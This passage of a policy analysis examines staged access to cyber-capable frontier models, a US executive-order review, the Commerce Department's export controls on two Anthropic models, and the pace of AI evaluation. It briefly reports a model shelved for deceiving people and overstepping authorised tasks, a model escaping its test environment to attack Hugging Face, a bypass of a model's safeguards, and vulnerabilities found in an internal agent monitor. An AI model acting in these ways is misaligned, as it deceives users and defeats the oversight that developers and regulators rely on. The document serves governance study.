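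VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it duplicates a known flaw or the maintainer is unlikely to repair it. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They decided that 19 weren't security flaws and that the other six were minor. Curl may not be typical, but every false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a repair.

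### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI had a similar system by May 2026, with three versions of GPT-5.5. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes a standard version for everyone, one for verified defenders, and a more permissive one for authorised attack exercises. In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, but that the model can still refuse some requests because of how OpenAI trained it. Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Defenders wanted these models because ordinary ones kept refusing their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

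Applicants for either level must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign a binding agreement. Since September they have also needed a physical security key to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough (*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*). Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the models into their own products, but their customers don't get direct access.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in the core of a well-known operating system (SecurityBrief UK). Google fixed the Chrome flaw. OpenAI was still working with the developers on the others.

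In early August, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra after tests showed that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released it about a month later. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work and planned to release stronger functions in stages through Daybreak.

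On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers got it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. OpenAI plans to extend access to everyone in Daybreak Red. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's test on known Linux flaws, the model built working attacks for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

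OpenAI also uses trusted access for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research. Vetting makes sense there too, but the argument that early access gives defenders time is weaker. Mozilla can fix a browser and send the update to its users within days, whereas defending against a new virus requires vaccines, treatments or better detection, which take much longer. In biology, restricting a model therefore helps mainly by keeping it away from people who would misuse it, which requires the restriction to last.

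### Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first on its overall index on 28 October 2026, nine points above Google's previous model. The ranking shows how capable Carbon was, but not who the selected users were, what they found, or what Google would require before letting in more people. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether Google was staging the deployment or just giving favoured customers early access.

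In September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

Trusted access would have been a poor solution to this problem. Vetting keeps a dangerous tool away from people with bad intentions, but a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions can do so with any user, including an honest hospital. Vetted users might notice such behaviour sooner, but they would still be exposed to it.

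The decision also shows that a safety test can stop a commercial release, which didn't happen with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it presumably thought this model met the standard. The release is more reassuring if OpenAI corrected the underlying behaviour than if it only improved the model's test results.

### Whether defenders got a head start

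Restricted access gives defenders a useful head start if they can find a flaw, write a patch and install it before attackers get a similar model. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in the hospital's records software, takes a month to confirm it and two weeks to write a patch, and the hospital waits three months to install it because an update means taking the system offline. The hospital then needs a lead of four and a half months over attackers.

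The lead over rival developers was shorter than that. OpenAI said Astra had reached its Critical level about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lead over attackers has probably lasted longer, because OpenAI also restricted its model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, a period that has just begun.

Open-weight models will more completely end the head start that staged release gives vetted users, because nobody can vet the people who download them. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest closed models.

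Some defenders, such as Mozilla, have used the time well. Mozilla employs the people who repair Firefox and can send updates directly to its users. Volunteer projects have done much worse. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or a little over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to repair the roughly 4,500 reported flaws still open, even if nobody reported another one.

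That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of the open reports are wrong or too minor to act on, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly. But a patch protects people only after they install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

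Most defenders may lack staff to repair flaws more than they lack access to the strongest model. As OpenAI puts it, "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization." Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched from Anthropic's reports in seven months. The flaws in the companies' code may have been less serious, but the companies also had staff who could make the repairs.

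Others were also able to find some of the flaws. VulnCheck found that another company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed one in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers with similar tools might have found it too.

One round of early access didn't make Firefox safe from the next model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview in the spring, but in the autumn GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 that Mozilla rated highly severe. Some may have been in newer code, and others may have been too hard for the earlier model to find. Either way, defenders will need early access to each new model.

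VulnCheck argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because there would also be few attacks if defenders had repaired the flaws first, and attackers may have used flaws that Anthropic never found. Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The head start seems to have been real for large companies that maintain their own software, but small for the volunteers whose code many of those companies also use.

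### Who is left out and who makes money

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in 1,000 of them had access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among the 200 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). A small hospital benefits only if its software suppliers get access, fix their products and pass on the updates.

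Anthropic had a sensible reason for starting with large suppliers, since it estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But the choice also affects competition, because security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners while smaller rivals had to wait. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). When Fable 5 came out, some early users called the split between it and Mythos 5 a "preview of AI inequality" (Barlow, *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, 2026).

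Restricting access to a model can also serve a company's commercial interests. Axios points out that it lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them from most people, at a time when both were considering going public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a way to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, although the article considers the split between Mythos and Fable reasonable.

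There is little evidence that Anthropic restricted the model mainly to make money. It gave away much of the early use, opened a public version after nine weeks, and cut the price. Mythos Preview was due to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, while Mythos 5 costs $10 and $50. A company trying to profit from scarcity would probably have restricted the model for longer.

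Commercial pressure may be a bigger problem in the other direction, by encouraging a company to widen access before its safeguards are ready. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because the company that earns money from each new customer also decides when it is safe to admit the next group. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. In October, it replaced the programme's single list of partners with three levels of access, but security teams still had to apply to Anthropic.

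## Who decides who gets access first and when access widens?

Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing, and OpenAI decides who qualifies for Daybreak. In June 2026 the US government began taking part in these decisions. It set up a voluntary review for the strongest models, barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and asked OpenAI to launch its next model only to customers that officials had cleared.

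### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so the review wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

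Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next.

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days run before the release to partners, not the release to the public. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and officials use all 30 days, partners get it on 31 March. If the partners then test it for six weeks, the public gets it in mid-May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft was voluntary too.

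Section 3 also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another part of the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order could also widen access for some small organisations. It requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

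The framework was ready by 3 August, an official said in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, adds that they were still discussing whether to meet again to settle the details. Only companies in the process would see those details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders couldn't find out, including which models it covers. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since.

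*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out open-weight models. This is odd because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Models too weak to be dangerous fall below the NSA's threshold anyway, so the exemption only affects those strong enough to reach it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

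Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

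Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about what Amazon found. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller result, in which the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write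 the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's account is more specific, and other researchers could check it if they had the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' version. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and Amazon won't discuss what it told the government.

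Accounts also differ on how Anthropic behaved. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and of not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic said the company was told in the first call that it had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, was given no details, and never refused to fix anything.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

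By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for government tests, and report serious bypasses quickly.

A temporary halt can be reasonable when officials have alarming evidence and need time to find out how serious it is. In this case, the most useful check was to give the same task to models already on sale, and Anthropic said on the first evening that it had done so. If its results were right, keeping Fable 5 offline for 19 days denied attackers very little.

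Anthropic also objected that every developer's safeguards have some narrow bypass, so a government that recalled models for this reason would stop all releases. This is a good argument against recalling a model for just any bypass, but some bypasses are worse than others. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

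- How much can an attacker do with the bypass that existing tools don't already allow?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first question. It might score high on the third, because it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's outline doesn't explain how to combine the scores. If assessors added them, an easy bypass that gives attackers nothing new could look fairly serious. Multiplying them would avoid this, because a bypass that adds no ability would score zero however easy it was.

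### The preview of GPT-5.6

The government got involved earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the launch while officials built their review. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

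OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI said it was complying because this seemed the surest route to a wide release within weeks. It opposed making the process a "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, security teams and partners abroad. This objection has some merit for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders outside the 20 companies couldn't use the model to fix them.

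CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the release, and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied the approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

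The preview lasted 13 days, and outsiders know very little about what the review found. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman didn't describe the changes. The changes might have fixed a serious weakness or merely reassured officials.

The review also did nothing about the danger from OpenAI's own use of Sol, since officials were deciding which customers could use it. On 8 July, the day before the public launch, Sol escaped the test environment in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

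### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics on the left and right think the government has created a de facto licence. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument and describes the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight.

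The White House says that the executive order forbids licensing and that any testing is voluntary. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). But about a week before the White House denied granting permission, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

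The critics are probably right about the pressure companies feel. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and officials blamed the export controls on the company's response to their concerns. A developer that refuses a voluntary request therefore has reason to fear a binding order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that no law authorizes, but a company might still prefer not to sue. Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that a public fight with the government could have interfered with both.

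A licensing system would normally have written rules, but even the deadline for the American review is unclear. Tech Policy Press points out that officials haven't defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when time runs out. It proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model. This would stop a slow agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would let a dangerous model through if the agency was short of testers. Allowing officials one extension, with written reasons, could reduce that risk.

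The choice of trusted partners is just as open. The Center for American Progress imagines a government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published rules wouldn't prevent it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners.

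Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. The big developers have seen the framework, while smaller ones have to guess what officials will want and might also struggle to keep engineers in Washington for two weeks. But few small companies can train a model that reaches the threshold, and those that publish their weights are exempt. The greater advantage may go to security companies that get a model before their rivals, as some did with Glasswing.

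The best argument for the officials is that some damage can't be undone. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's records, withdrawing it the next day won't get the records back. Keeping the test itself secret also makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and hostile governments could learn what American testers look for. These reasons don't apply to the deadline, the criteria for partners or a right of appeal. California publishes the minimum test mileage for driverless cars and its reasons for rejecting objections without making the cars more dangerous.

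### Other ways to place the decision

The main alternatives differ in who can stop a release and how much evidence they need.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | Its own tests and thresholds |
| Embedded evaluators | Still the developer | The same, plus the evaluators' findings |
| Executive Order 14409 | Formally, still the developer | Government tests, including a classified one |
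| Export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Department, at least for foreign users | A security concern that its letter didn't detail |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, if the government asks | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Mandatory testing | Depends on the law | Results of the required tests |

A developer that decides alone can act quickly and knows its model best. It will sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But it also sets its own thresholds and loses money with each delay.

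Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two of the developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

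Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only persuade Anthropic or warn the public. Even a public warning may leave out the most useful evidence. When METR published an assessment in November of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors speed up too.

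Evaluators inside a company could still solve a problem that the American review leaves open, because they can see how staff use a model months before any customer gets it. They might have noticed OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May. According to Gao, Google has proposed a more formal arrangement in which an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, would check developers' voluntary safety audits.

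Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to the courts. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

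The draft partly fits what Anthropic asked for in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Under the draft, a judge would have had to hear Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same as Fable 5, and the government would probably have lost. It would almost certainly also have lost over GPT-5.6, because officials wanted to restrict that model to test it.

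That second case shows the main weakness of the bill's standard. The government may need to hold a model back for a few weeks to learn whether it is dangerous, but the draft would require it to prove the danger first. The word "imminent" makes this harder, because a model might be able to shut down a power grid without anyone having planned to use it that way. For an open-weight model, proof that someone is about to misuse it would come too late.

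The Center for American Progress suggests letting the executive restrict a model temporarily before a court reviews the decision. The executive would have to disclose what it had done, and the developer could challenge the restriction in court. Acting first suits a fast-moving danger better, as long as the restriction expires soon unless a judge extends it. Otherwise, a developer could win its case after losing its customers to competitors.

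In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be tested, and a mandate would close that gap. But the call doesn't give anyone the power to stop the release of a model that fails. Governments would have to write that power into law and decide what counts as failing.

They would also need access to the models, many of which are American. Conner lists as an open question whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order's ban on all foreign nationals would, on its face, have locked out British testers at the UK's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

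## Can the three tools keep pace with AI capabilities?

The three tools mostly cannot keep pace with frontier models, because a taxonomy update, a sandbox trial or a change in the law usually takes longer than a leading developer needs to release its next model. They keep up better with products that stay the same for a year or more, as long as nobody replaces the underlying model.

### How far apart the speeds are

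Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The best models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched it in March, although people could solve all of it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

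| Oversight | Time | AI development | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of the MIT repository | 4 to 8 months | Google releases four models | 7 weeks |
| Second phase of the AI Airlock | 13 months | Best ARC-AGI-3 score rises from under 1% to 70.3% (100% on the adapted setup) | 8 months |
| From the AI Act's entry into force to the national sandbox deadline | 3 years | Anthropic's models make two years' progress at the earlier rate | About 1 year |
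| US government review of a model | Up to 30 days | Anthropic follows Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview | 2 months |

Google releases a new model about every two weeks, so a 30-day review of one model would end after its successor was out. If officials had started reviewing Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, when it topped Artificial Analysis's index, they could have finished as late as 27 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

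This comparison is a little unfair to the officials, who can review several models at once. If Google released a model every two weeks and each review took 30 days, officials would on average be reviewing about two Google models at a time, or about six models in total if two competitors kept the same pace. They would need more testers, but not necessarily shorter reviews. Also, not every release is more capable than the last, and models below the NSA's threshold wouldn't need a review.

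METR's "twice as fast" estimate is also less certain than it sounds. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago. METR measured only well-specified tasks and isn't sure how closely performance on them tracks general ability.

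The range matters for the slower tools. A 13-month Airlock phase spans as much progress as about 25 months did before if the rate is 1.9 times the old one, or about 14 months if it is 1.1 times. Even without acceleration, 13 months would be long enough for several generations of models. The MIT repository's last known update, in December 2025, predates ARC-AGI-3.

### Where the time goes

Suppose patients start letting an AI assistant on their phone fill in the hospital's triage form. The assistant writes fluently but occasionally adds a symptom the patient doesn't have. To fix this, someone has to name the risk, build a test for it, finish a trial, and act on the result. Each step can cause a delay.

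Delays in naming a risk hurt taxonomies most, as happened with multi-agent risks in the MIT repository. Formal standards can be slower still. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that existing AI risk management standards, including two from 2023, mainly address narrow systems, and that the technology has changed too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. A standards committee normally needs such a consensus. Waiting for it will make the committee late, but proceeding without it may mean telling companies to use a method that researchers abandon a year later.

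The biggest problem for isolated test environments is the time it takes to build a test. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. To measure longer time horizons, METR needs harder tasks and people to attempt them, and timing one expert on a 40-hour task takes at least a working week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. It also describes a benchmark in which models reproduce published research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A test that takes a year to build may therefore be useful for only a few months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,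 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Trials take longest to finish in regulatory sandboxes, where a company may wait three months for an answer before starting a trial that lasts several more. Outside reviews of a developer's own reports can also lag behind new models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the claims in Anthropic's February report about the risks of automated research. The report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review appeared.

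The delay did help METR reach a sounder verdict on Opus 4.6, though a late review can leave readers with no information about the newer model. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. By May, however, it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field, so METR agreed with the conclusion.

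Delays in acting on results harm staged deployment most. A sandbox report can still improve the rules if a regulator acts on it a year later, but a stage is wasted if the next group of users gets the model before anyone has dealt with what the previous group found. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws from Project Glasswing shows how long it can take to deal with findings. Making a decision more trustworthy can also slow it down. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that adding independent assessors to the American review would take extra time and resources, though it thinks this is manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have the staff and secure facilities.

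The delays add up when the steps happen in order. For the phone assistants, suppose it takes four months to name the risk, three to build a test, seven to get into a sandbox and finish a trial, and three to install the fix, for a total of 17 months. If the authority cut a four-month trial to two months, the total would fall by only about an eighth. The hospital would save more time by overlapping the steps, for instance by writing a test as soon as a nurse notices an odd form instead of waiting for the risk to be listed.

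### Test results expire

A model's abilities can grow after release, even if the developer never changes the model. Users connect it to new tools, give it more time to work, or find a use that testers didn't think of. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. In AISI's cyber tests, models also did better with a larger token limit.

Rules can also fail to cover this growth. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments were writing laws on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers were already turning to models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. A law based only on the computing power used in pretraining would not cover that improvement.

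Only negative results expire in this way, because a model that can do something today will still be able to do it next year. Testers could put an expiry date on negative results and list the test conditions, such as the tools, token limit and model version.

The hospital's results for the triage assistant could become outdated as patients change their behavior. If a third of patients now use a phone assistant, the error rate from last year's trial may no longer apply.

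### Reviews triggered by ability, and safety margins

One remedy is to review a model when it reaches a certain ability instead of on a fixed date. Companies' capability thresholds already work this way, and one such threshold led OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. An annual review could easily have missed that model.

It is hard to know when a model has crossed the threshold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between people could shift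 a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.

If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress (log₂ 2.3 is 1.2, and 1.2 × 4 is 4.8). A review triggered at a horizon of 12 hours might therefore happen five months early or late. ErnestScribbler found the trend much more reliable than any single score, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A sensible rule would use both, triggering a review when a model reaches the threshold or after a few months, whichever comes first.

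Developers can also allow for error by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. This safety margin has to cover the progress a model might make between two tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. At that rate, a margin of four points would normally be enough with a test every three months.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher (read off a graph) than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A model that tested safely below the threshold for extra safeguards in February could therefore have had a successor well above it in April. Only a safety margin of at least about eight points would have covered that jump, but at the normal pace of progress, a margin that size would mean adding expensive safeguards six months before a model needs them. A company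 might accept that for biological weapons but not for a less serious risk. A general index is also only a rough guide to a particular danger, because a model can improve at hacking much faster than it improves overall.

### Forecasts of ability

A good forecast of AI capabilities would give testers time to build the next test before they need it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety research by importance and by how much $10 million could achieve. Research into how abilities emerge and grow with scale, which helps with forecasting, ranked first. But only three people rated its importance and four rated what the money could achieve, so a single extra answer could have changed the order. Monitoring AI agents ranked fourth, on slightly firmer evidence from nine raters.

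Recent forecasts haven't been reliable. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours three weeks later, and in March Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, reached at least 16 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, made this mistake despite being well informed and having already allowed for some acceleration.

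Part of the problem is that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Forecasts that extended the older trend would have been too low.

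Forecasts can still help if testing institutes plan for the fast end of the range, which in Cotra's case was 40 hours. An institute that plans for the most likely outcome will be late about half the time, even when its forecasts are perfect. Planning for the fast end means accepting that some of the harder tests will be ready before they are needed.

### Automated testing and continuous monitoring

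AI can already run and grade tests much faster than people can, but METR's latest results suggest that it can't yet design good ones. METR asked models to invent new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none useful. Automation has therefore done little so far to speed up deciding what to measure, which is the slow part of the work. Given how quickly models have improved at other tasks, this limit may not last long.

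Continuous monitoring of a system avoids the wait for a formal trial. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things inside a company: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its first figures and intends to let outside evaluators monitor such measures. This monitoring could detect within days a change that a yearly report would miss.

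Outsiders will trust the numbers only if they can check them, which has been difficult. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. Their findings cover the system as it was up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this.

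Monitoring also misses whatever nobody has thought to measure. For example, counting how often nurses overrule the triage assistant won't reveal that phone assistants are now writing the forms.

### Slower development

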